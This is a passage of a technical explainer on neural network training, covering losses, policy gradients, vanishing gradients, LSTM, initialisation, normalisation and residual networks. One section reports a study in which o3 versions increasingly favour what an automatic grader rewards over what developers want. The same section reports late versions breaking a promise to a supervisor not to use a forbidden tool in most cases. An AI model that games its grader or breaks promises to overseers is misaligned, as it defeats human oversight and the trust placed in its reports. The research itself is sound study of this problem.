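| 0.01 | −0.0098 | −0.99 |
| 0.001 | −0.0010 | −0.999 |

With squared error, the signal is strongest at an output of one third and gets weaker as the output gets worse.

Hopfield (1987), in *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks*, compared the two losses for units with outputs between −1 and 1 and found the same missing factor, but he was more interested in what the outputs mean. Researchers at the time trained units toward arbitrary targets such as 0.8 and −0.8. With an entropy loss, the output can be read as the network's estimate of a probability, which the network can learn from a large training set of yes-or-no answers.

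Hopfield tested this on an invented problem of diagnosing appendicitis from eight noisy measurements, with only 20 training cases. A network trained with squared error on the true diagnoses got 12.6% of new cases wrong. A network trained with the entropy loss on an expert's probabilities got 8.4% wrong, the same as the expert. Some of this improvement came from the expert's better information rather than the loss, since a network trained with squared error on the expert's yes-or-no verdicts got 10.5% wrong.

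### Words, images and preferences

Cross-entropy extends easily from two answers to many. A language model computes a sum $s_k$ for every word (strictly, every token) that might come next and turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each word that actually came next:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad E = -\sum_t \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

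The error signal for each candidate is again its probability minus its target. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, the loss is 1.61 and the error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

Image generators often learn by removing noise. Training takes a real image $x$, mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$, and asks the network $g$ to work out what the noise was:

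$$\tilde x = \sqrt{1 - \beta}\,x + \sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon, \qquad E = \lVert \varepsilon - g(\tilde x, \beta) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the proportion of noise, and the loss is the squared error summed over all pixels. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

A loss can even represent a matter of taste. People find it hard to give an answer a score but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. A network called a reward model therefore computes a score $r$ for each answer, and its loss depends on the difference. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

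$$E = -\ln f(r_A - r_B),$$

where $f$ is the sigmoid. With scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the model gives A a 62% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.47. The derivatives are −0.38 for A's score and +0.38 for B's, so gradient descent moves the two scores apart. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

### Several modules, one loss

Because backpropagation isn't limited to layers of units, LeCun and colleagues could treat a whole reading system as a chain of modules. Each module has a forward and a backward procedure, and any modules that have both can be joined and trained on one overall loss.

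One of their systems read words written with a pen on a tablet. It cut each word into possible characters in many different ways, scored every piece with a convolutional network, and picked the best sequence of characters. Training the network separately on single characters is simpler, but in use the network also has to reject badly cut pieces, which are hard to label. For example, the right half of a cut-up 4 could be labelled as a 1 or as no character at all. If the loss applies to the whole word, training needs only the correct word, not a label for each piece.

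Backpropagation can pass through the choice of the best sequence of characters, even though that step may not seem to have a derivative. In the simplest version of the method, each sequence has a total penalty, and the system takes the smallest total. Suppose two ways of cutting the word have penalties of 3 and 5. Raising any penalty in the first sequence by 0.01 raises the minimum by 0.01, and raising one in the second changes nothing. The derivatives are therefore 1 and 0, and backpropagation can continue from there into the network.

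On a test of 881 words, word-level training cut the share of misread words from 4.6% to 3.2% with a dictionary of about 25,000 words, and from 22.5% to 17% without one. This stage used another 3,500 words of training data, which may account for part of the gain. Training the parts together mattered much less in the check reader, where LeCun and colleagues call its importance "only minor" because they trained only a small subset of the parameters that way.

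### Smooth substitutes and borrowed derivatives

The quantity people care about, such as the number of misclassified images, often has no useful derivative. Instead, people usually minimise something smooth that tends to fall along with it, such as cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy and the number of mistakes can rank networks differently. Suppose a network sorts three images into two classes and gives the right class a probability of 0.51 each time. It makes no mistakes, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. Another network gives the right classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4. It gets one image wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.31, so training would favour it.

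A different problem arises when a network makes a random choice partway through the calculation. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered a unit whose output comes from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both of which the network computes. (This is the Ronald Williams of the 1986 paper.) He wrote the output as

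$$y = \mu + \sigma z, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial \mu} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial \sigma} = z,$$

where $z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. The randomness now enters from outside, like another input, and the path from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the loss is smooth. If $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $z = -1.2$, the output is 1.4. With a target of 3 and half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is −1.6 for $\mu$ and $-1.6 \times -1.2 = 1.92$ for $\sigma$. This is now known as the reparameterisation trick. It doesn't work for a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, because no smooth formula produces a jump.

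For such units, the straight-through estimate uses the hard step in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass with a function whose slope is 1. In the hand-made XOR network from the beginning, the hidden unit feeds the output with a weight of −2, and the true derivative for the hidden unit's sum is zero. If the output is too high and has an error signal of 0.3, the straight-through estimate for the hidden unit is 0.3 × −2 = −0.6. Gradient descent then raises the hidden unit's sum, which is sensible because the unit lowers the output when it is active.

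Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. The estimate is biased, meaning that it is wrong even on average. It has the right sign with a single layer of such units, but may not with more layers. They tested it on MNIST digits, in a network where 2,000 on-off gates decided which hidden units to use, with about a tenth of the gates on at a time. The straight-through network had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven versions they compared, while a version with an unbiased estimate had 1.89%.

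An estimate that is slightly wrong every time can evidently be more useful than one that is right on average but very noisy. But *MuProp* (2015) presents a less noisy unbiased estimate that clearly beat straight-through on some tasks. Straight-through estimates are still used. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies one to simulations that select a single reaction at each step, using a smooth version of the choice in the backward pass, and reports that it works well despite the bias.

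### Learning from a reward

All these methods need a formula for the loss. Sometimes there is only a score, such as whether a program passed its tests, and no way to see how the score depends on the output. In 1992, Williams published a family of rules for this case, which he called REINFORCE. They are the basis of what researchers now call policy gradient methods.

Take a unit that outputs 1 with probability $p = f(s)$, where $f$ is the sigmoid, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards it receives a reward, $R_1$ if it chose 1 and $R_0$ if it chose 0. The average reward and its derivative are

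$$\bar R = pR_1 + (1 - p)R_0, \qquad \frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial s} = p(1 - p)(R_1 - R_0).$$

The unit can't use the second formula, because it receives only one of the two rewards. Williams's estimate is $(y - p)R$, where $y$ is the choice and $R$ the reward that followed. With probability $p$ this equals $(1-p)R_1$, and with probability $1-p$ it equals $-pR_0$. Its average is $p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$, which is the correct derivative.

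A single estimate can still be far off. If $p = 0.5$, $R_1 = 11$ and $R_0 = 10$, the true derivative is 0.25, but the estimate is either 5.5 or −5. Subtracting a fixed number $b$, the baseline, from the reward doesn't change the average estimate, because $y - p$ averages to zero. With $b = 10.5$, the estimate is either $0.5 \times 0.5$ or $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$, both of which equal 0.25. A baseline doesn't make the estimate exact in real problems, but Williams reports that one based on recent rewards can speed up learning greatly.

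The rule also works for a whole network with random outputs. For each weight, the estimate is

$$(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial w}.$$

Backpropagation computes the second factor, because the probability of an output is a smooth function of the weights even when the reward is not. For a language model, $y$ is a complete answer, and $-\ln p(y)$ is the next-word loss on that answer. The model writes an answer, and a program or a reward model scores it. Training raises the probability of the answer's words if the score was above the baseline and lowers it if the score was below. Evolution strategies need no derivatives of either the reward or the network.

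Language models trained by reinforcement learning still combine the two methods. *HTPO* (2026) traces most current algorithms for this stage of training back to REINFORCE. One of them, GRPO, gets its baseline by having the model answer the same question several times. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its formula, in which the weight on answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

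If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Many of these algorithms take several training steps on the same batch of answers, although the model has changed since it wrote them. They correct for this by multiplying the weight by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. They also limit the effect of this ratio. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), this limit discourages large changes and reduces noise.

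GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so a good step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake. For the same reason, Williams had found his own rule especially slow when a single reward followed a long series of choices. He also had no proof that it would converge, and he found that some obvious choices of reward led networks to poor solutions, so he often had to choose the reward carefully.

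### The loss as written and the goal behind it

Training lowers the loss as written, which may not match what its designer wanted. LeCun and colleagues describe a simple case using LeNet-5, where each digit has a fixed template of 84 numbers and the loss is the squared distance between the last hidden layer's activity and the template for the correct digit. If training could also change the templates, it could make all ten identical and make the hidden layer produce that pattern for every image. The loss would be zero, but the network's output would not depend on the image. A loss that also pushes the activity away from the wrong templates rules this out.

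Such a failure is easy to notice because the network is useless, but it is harder to tell when a network does the right thing in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Both behaviours earned the same reward, so the gradient did not favour the intended one.

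Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a more general version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's answers. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. They call the second reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

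To separate them, the researchers changed what a model had learned about the grader. They trained two copies of the model, with the ordinary next-word loss, on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing Python code (list comprehensions) and users who prefer another (for-loops). The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies programming tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's. A positive gap means that the model's code followed the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to cover both preferences because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that users want the same thing and write comprehensions to please them.

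They checked the method on models trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The main test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

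The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
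|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. The results come from a single training run of one model, but Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

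More training may not remove the tendency. If a program has learned to run right instead of towards the coin, the usual remedy is to move the coin so that running right loses reward. But changing what the grader rewards also changes what a reward-seeking model tries to do, so the model still gets full marks if it predicts the grader correctly.

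## Why did very deep networks stay hard to train until the 2010s?

Backpropagation computes an exact gradient for a network of any depth, but for two decades it was little help in training networks with many layers. Glorot and Bengio (2010) write in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that nobody appears to have trained such networks successfully before 2006. LeCun's convolutional networks were a partial exception, though even LeNet-5 had only seven layers. By the end of 2015, researchers at Microsoft had trained a network with 1,202 layers.

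### One factor per layer

The simplest deep network has a single unit in each layer. On the way back, every layer multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of an activation function. If $w_{l+1}$ is the weight from layer $l$ to the next, the error signal in the first of $L$ layers is

$$\delta_1 = \delta_L \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} w_{l+1}\,f'(s_l).$$

The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4. With weights of 1, going back through ten layers multiplies the error signal by at most $(1/4)^{10}$, which is less than a millionth. The slope only reaches 1/4 when a unit's output is 0.5. At an output of 0.9 it is 0.09, and ten layers leave less than a ten-billionth of the signal.

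This shrinkage is the vanishing gradient problem. If the factors are larger than 1, the signal grows instead, and the gradient explodes.

| Factor per layer | After 2 layers | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00000095 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ |

Many networks of the 1980s had only one or two hidden layers, so multiplying the gradient by 0.25 at each layer did little harm. Over 50 layers, even a factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks the gradient to about 0.5% of its original size, which is too small to train the early layers well.

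When the gradient explodes, one step of gradient descent can move the weights far from any useful values. Programmers often cap the length of the gradient, which is crude but works fairly well. When the gradient vanishes, the lowest layers hardly change, so the layers above receive nearly random features. Larger steps don't help, because a step size that suits the bottom layer may be a million times too large for the top.

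In a layer with many units, the error signal is a sum over many paths. Extra paths don't reliably make up for the signal's shrinkage along each one, because the paths' contributions can have opposite signs and cancel.

### Remembering an input

Recurrent networks ran into the problem early because each time step acts as a layer when the network is unrolled. In his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) asked why these networks took so long to learn to store an input until it was needed. He traced this to the error signal, which backpropagation multiplies by a slope and a weight at each step, so that it shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. In his experiments, most outputs stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the sigmoid's average slope is 0.22, and the weights started with an average size of 0.1. With these values, the signal along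 a single path shrinks by almost 98% at each step.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains why starting with larger weights generally doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a sigmoid unit's only input is its own last output, which was 1. Its sum then equals the weight $w$, and the factor for this step is $w\,f'(w)$.

| Weight | Slope | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
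| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

A large weight pushes the unit onto the flat part of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. But if other inputs hold the sum near zero, a weight above 4 can still make the signal explode. Hochreiter had seen this too. When he kept part of a network fixed, other weights often grew until they overflowed the computer's number format, and smaller steps only delayed the overflow.

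Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found a conflict between storing information and learning to store it. They gave a single unit the task of remembering one bit:

$$a_t = w\tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t.$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 in the middle. If $w$ is greater than 1, the unit has two resting states, one on each side of zero, and a little noise can't push it from one to the other. Training could adjust the first three inputs $h_t$, and the rest were random noise. At the end of each sequence, the unit had to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

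| Weight | Resting states | Factor per step | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.89 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | ±1.92 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The larger weight protects the memory better but shrinks the error signal faster. A resting state is stable because small disturbances shrink with each step, and the error signal shrinks with them because the derivative measures how much of a disturbance is left. Near zero, with a weight of 1.25, disturbances grow by 25% per step, so the gradient doesn't vanish, but the noise grows as well. Bengio and colleagues show that the same trade-off applies to a broad class of systems that store information in stable states. In their experiments with sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the starting weight was small, and longer sequences made success much less likely.

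### A memory cell with a factor of exactly 1

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's solution, long short-term memory (LSTM), uses a unit for which the factor $w\,f'(s)$ equals 1 at every step. The unit has no activation function and feeds back to itself with a fixed weight of 1. In the earlier example of a recurrent unit, the error signal halved with each step back because the weight was 0.5. With a weight of 1, it would have stayed the same.

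Such a unit keeps whatever enters it, which causes a new difficulty. The same incoming weight has to let in the input worth remembering and shut out everything that follows. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, since the stored value should affect the rest of the network only when it is relevant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two gates, which are sigmoid units with weights of their own:

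$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,g(a_t), \qquad y_t = o_t\,h(c_t).$$

Here $c$ is the stored value, $a$ is the cell's summed input, and $g$ and $h$ are smooth functions that keep the numbers in a reasonable range. The input gate $i$ and the output gate $o$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cell has to store the first of 100 inputs, which is 0.8, and the other 99 add or subtract 0.5 at random. If the input gate stays open, the noise typically adds up to about 5, much more than the stored value. If the gate drops to 0.01 after the first input, the noise adds up to about 0.05.

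This avoids the conflict that Bengio and colleagues had found, because the cell doesn't rely on a stable resting state to cancel noise. The gates keep the noise out, and the network learns by gradient descent when to open them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained their networks to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, although only on artificial tasks. They had to make these tasks hard, because they had found that guessing weights at random solved many earlier test problems faster than the methods proposed for them.

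### Layer-by-layer pretraining

The first widely used remedy for networks with many layers was to avoid sending an error signal through all of them at the start. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues trained a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. In one common version of the method, the first hidden layer learns to represent the input well enough for another set of weights to reconstruct it. Its weights then stay fixed while the second hidden layer learns to represent the first layer's outputs, and so on up the network. After an output layer is added, ordinary backpropagation trains the whole network on labelled examples. Hinton's version used restricted Boltzmann machines, which have no connections within a layer and are much easier to train than the Boltzmann machines of the 1980s.

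Each layer has its own training signal, so learning doesn't depend on a long product of factors. When backpropagation takes over, the lower layers already compute useful features, so small corrections may be enough. Schmidhuber had used a related method with recurrent networks in the early 1990s. One network learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it had failed to predict, so a second network had a much shorter sequence to process.

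Erhan, Bengio and colleagues note in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) that the best results on labelled tasks often involved pretraining. According to Glorot and Bengio, the advantage remained even when a program could generate unlimited training images, so pretraining did more than make up for a shortage of examples. They cite evidence that pretraining starts the network in a region of weights from which gradient descent reaches solutions that do better on new data.

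But the last stage was the same backpropagation that had failed before, so the method also showed that much of the trouble came from the starting weights. In a 2007 study, Bengio's group had already found that adding layers one at a time helped even when every stage used labels. This suggested that researchers should look for a simpler way to choose good starting weights.

### What went wrong in the first steps

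Glorot and Bengio observed ordinary deep networks during training. The networks had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units and were trained to recognise triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in small images. With sigmoid units, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell to nearly 0 almost at once. A network with four hidden layers stayed like this for about 100 training periods before it slowly recovered, and a network with five never recovered.

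Their explanation starts from a tendency that Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed in 1985. Early in training, gradient descent pushes the outputs of hidden units that don't yet help toward zero, and the output layer relies on its biases instead. A sigmoid's curve is flat where its output is near zero, so error signals can no longer reach the layers below. Networks with tanh units didn't get stuck in this way, because tanh is steepest at zero.

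### The variance rule for starting weights

The other problem was the size of the random starting weights. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs $y_i$, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Each product $w_iy_i$ then has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ times the average of $y^2$. The variances of the products add up, so

$$\text{Var}(s) = n\,\sigma^2\,\overline{y^2}.$$

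Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so $\overline{y^2}$ is about the variance of the sums in the layer below. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by $n\sigma^2$. In the backward pass, a unit adds up error signals from the $n'$ units above it, so the variance of the error signals changes by a factor of $n'\sigma^2$ per layer. Keeping both steady would require

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n'}.$$

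If the layers differ in width, no value satisfies both, and Glorot and Bengio chose the compromise $2/(n + n')$.

Researchers had usually drawn the weights uniformly from between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. That gives a variance of $1/(3n)$, so every layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third. After ten layers, the signals are 1/243 of their original size. In a tanh network, Glorot and Bengio found that each layer preserved about 0.5 of a signal's size with the old weights and 0.8 with the new ones.

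They also found that, at the start of training, the derivatives for the weights were about equally large in all layers, even though the error signals were not. The derivative for a weight is the error signal times the incoming activity. When the weights are too small, the error signals shrink as they travel down through the layers, but the activities shrink as they travel up, and the two effects balance. So the lower layers didn't always learn the slowest, which complicates the usual explanation.

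The rule needs a change for rectified units, which output $\max(0, s)$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, point out that if the sums are spread evenly around zero, half of them become zero, and $\overline{y^2}$ is half the variance of the sums. In the backward pass, half of the slopes are 0 and the other half are 1, which gives the same factor of one half. The weights therefore need twice the variance:

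$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2 = 1, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2}{n}.$$

The table shows how much each choice multiplies the variance per layer, when all layers have the same width.

| Variance of starting weights | Tanh units, near zero | Rectified units |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(3n)$, earlier practice | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $1/n$, Glorot and Bengio | 1 | 1/2 |
| $2/n$, He and colleagues | 2 | 1 |

Without the doubling of the initial weights' variance, the signal's variance halves at each layer, so after 30 layers the signal is about 1/33,000 of its original size. In an experiment with a 30-layer network of rectified units, training with Glorot and Bengio's rule stalled and the gradients nearly vanished, but the network converged with the new rule. At 22 layers both rules worked, though the new one started reducing the error sooner, and at 14 layers the final accuracy was practically the same.

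Kaiming He and colleagues also explained a training failure that others had reported. Many image networks of the time started with random weights that had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. In one network with ten convolutional layers, this made the error signal about 17,000 times smaller than it should have been by the time it had travelled back to the second layer.

Even with the corrected rule, the typical signal slowly shrinks. The rule keeps the average squared signal steady over all possible random starts, but a few starts with very large signals keep that average up. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) raises the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.354 to 0.386 for layers of 16 units, where the typical signal would otherwise shrink by about 8% per layer. For 64 units the difference is only 2%, and for the wide layers of large models it hardly matters. Instead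 of deriving the scale from theory, Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, run some data through the network and rescale each layer in turn until the variance of its output is 1. This works for several kinds of activation function.

### Rectified units and the end of pretraining

Rectified units also remove one of the two sources of shrinkage. An active unit has a slope of 1, so on a path through active units only the weights change the size of the error signal. An inactive unit, however, passes back no error signal. To prevent this, a "leaky" version has a slope of 0.01 for negative sums, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. Kaiming He and colleagues let training choose the slope, which reduced the error of a 14-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, from 33.8% to 32.6%.

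*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) provided the clearest evidence that deep networks could do without pretraining. On tasks with many labelled examples, its rectifier networks did as well without pretraining as with it. Pretraining could still help when labels were scarce and unlabelled examples were plentiful.

A form of pretraining survived for a few more years in image recognition. In 2014, a group at Oxford started its deepest networks from the trained weights of a shallower one, because they wouldn't learn otherwise. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of up to 22 layers directly from random weights. Several of these networks combined missed the right class in their top five guesses on 4.94% of ImageNet test images, slightly better than the 5.1% reported for a person. By then, AlexNet had also shown that faster hardware and more labelled data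 could improve image recognition.

Layer-by-layer pretraining was therefore a useful workaround, but deep learning did not require it, and the method has largely disappeared. Learning from unlabelled data first, however, has become even more important. Developers of language models still call this stage "pretraining", but they train all the layers at once, by backpropagation on the next-word loss.

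### Keeping signals steady during training

Good starting weights guarantee nothing once the weights have begun to change. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalisation, which corrects the signals at every training step. For each unit, it takes the sums $s$ for all the examples in the current batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_B$:

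$$\hat s = \gamma\,\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma_B} + \beta.$$

Training can adjust the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. Suppose the sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, while $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the incoming weights were ten times as large, the sums would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the normalised values would be the same. In the backward pass, the larger weights multiply the error signal by ten and the normalisation divides it by ten. A layer with badly scaled weights therefore no longer makes the signals vanish or explode.

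Transformers generally use layer normalisation instead, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer separately for each token. Some versions don't subtract the mean and only divide by the root mean square of the activations.

### Residual connections

With normalisation and good starting weights, networks with tens of layers could learn, but adding more layers eventually made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the training images, so overfitting couldn't be the reason. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find that solution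 or one as good.

Their remedy was to make passing the input on the default. A residual block adds its input $x$ to whatever its layers compute:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push the block's weights toward zero. Adding the input to the block's output needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation, so networks with and without this addition could be compared fairly on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of validation images for which each network's first guess was wrong.

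| Depth | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, plain and residual networks were equally accurate, though the residual network learned faster. Increasing the depth to 34 layers made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network clearly better. Training plain networks three times as long didn't fix this. Residual networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers, which used a somewhat different block, had errors of 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty and got almost every training image right, but its test error was 7.93%, probably because it was too large for 50,000 training images.

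He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived what the addition does to the gradient. Applying the formula block after block gives

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\right).$$

The 1 carries the error signal directly from the top to any lower block without multiplying it by any weight or slope. Suppose each block has a single unit and $F$ has a slope of 0.1. Ten plain layers with this slope would reduce the signal to a ten-billionth of its original size, while ten residual blocks would multiply it by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. The 1 is the fixed weight of 1 from the LSTM cell, used across layers instead of time steps.

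The direct path works only if nothing interferes with it. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using a 110-layer network with 54 blocks.

| What happens to the input on the direct path | Test error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.61% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | over 20% |
| Multiplied by 0.5, with the block's output also halved | 12.35% |
| Multiplied by a learned gate, starting near 0.5 | 12.86% |
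| Multiplied by a learned gate, starting near 1 | 6.91% |
| Passed through an extra layer of weights | 12.22% |

Halving the signal 54 times leaves almost nothing, so the result in the second row is expected. The networks with gates or the extra layer could represent everything the ordinary residual network could, because training could have set these additions to pass the input on unchanged. They still had higher errors on the training images, so the difficulty was in the optimisation. Highway networks, which appeared shortly before residual networks, had used learned gates of this kind.

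In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues thought it unlikely that their plain networks failed because of vanishing gradients, since the networks had batch normalisation and their error signals had a healthy size. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly for some other reason, and left the question open. One later idea is that the gradients in deep plain networks "shatter", meaning that they change so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise, even when their size is right.

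Researchers have also disagreed about how the direct path helps. One hypothesis is that it shortens the error signal's route. In a network with 54 blocks, the signal can go through or around each one, and the routes that avoid most blocks may carry most of the signal. *Norm-Preservation* (2018) argues that shorter routes are only part of the explanation, because residual blocks also keep the signal's size nearly constant as it passes through them. The experiments with altered paths fit either view.

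### Normalisation in large transformers

A transformer has two kinds of sub-layer, attention, which combines information from different tokens, and ordinary layers that process each token separately. Each sub-layer has a residual connection and a normalisation step. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, and most large language models now normalise before the sub-layer:

$$\text{after: } x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\bigl(x_l + F_l(x_l)\bigr), \qquad \text{before: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\bigl(\text{LN}(x_l)\bigr).$$

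Normalising after the addition shrinks the error signal on the direct path. Suppose $x$ and $F(x)$ are equally large and unrelated. Their sum is then $\sqrt 2$ times as large as $x$, and the normalisation divides it by $\sqrt 2$. Chen and Wei (2026) show in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* that $L$ sub-layers multiply the error signal along the direct path by $2^{-L/2}$. For 100 sub-layers, that is about $10^{-15}$.

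Normalising before the sub-layer leaves the direct path unnormalised, so $x$ grows because nothing scales it back down. If every sub-layer adds an unrelated output of the same size, $x$ is about ten times as large as one output after 100 sub-layers, so the next one changes it by only about 10%. Later layers therefore contribute less and less, and adding layers improves the model less than it should.

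Chen and Wei, who work at ByteDance, want to keep the normalisation after the addition without losing the gradient. Their design, KEEL, multiplies the direct path by the number of sub-layers $L$ and normalises the input of $F$ as well:

$$x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\bigl(L\,x_l + F_l(\text{LN}(x_l))\bigr).$$

The factor for each sub-layer is now $L/\sqrt{L^2 + 1}$. For 1,000 sub-layers, the product of these factors is 0.9995. The drawback is that each sub-layer changes its input by only about one part in a thousand at the start of training. Chen and Wei trained models with more than 1,000 sub-layers (about half as many layers by the usual count) and report a 16.5% improvement on mathematics and coding over models that normalise before the sub-layer. Their calculation covers only the direct path and assumes that normalisation's scales have their initial values, so the training results are stronger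 evidence than the theory.

An earlier design, DeepNorm, relied partly on specially scaled starting weights. Chen and Wei found that DeepNorm often did worse than the usual arrangement in large language models. They think this is because training on trillions of tokens moves the weights so far that their starting values stop mattering.

Other recent work looks at the same trade-off. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) use optimal control theory, the field in which the backward pass first appeared, to find limits on how fast signals grow depending on where the normalisation is placed. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) deals with transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Normalising first gives these models better gradients, but their activations can grow without limit, so the models need another means of stabilisation. *Subcritical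 Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) studies models that replace layer normalisation with an S-shaped function applied to each number separately. It starts from the same requirement as the variance rule, that signals should neither vanish nor explode exponentially with depth.

### Adam and its successors

The update rule can also compensate for badly scaled gradients. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, and it became the standard rule for training transformers. For each weight, with derivative $g$, it keeps a running average of the derivative and another of its square:

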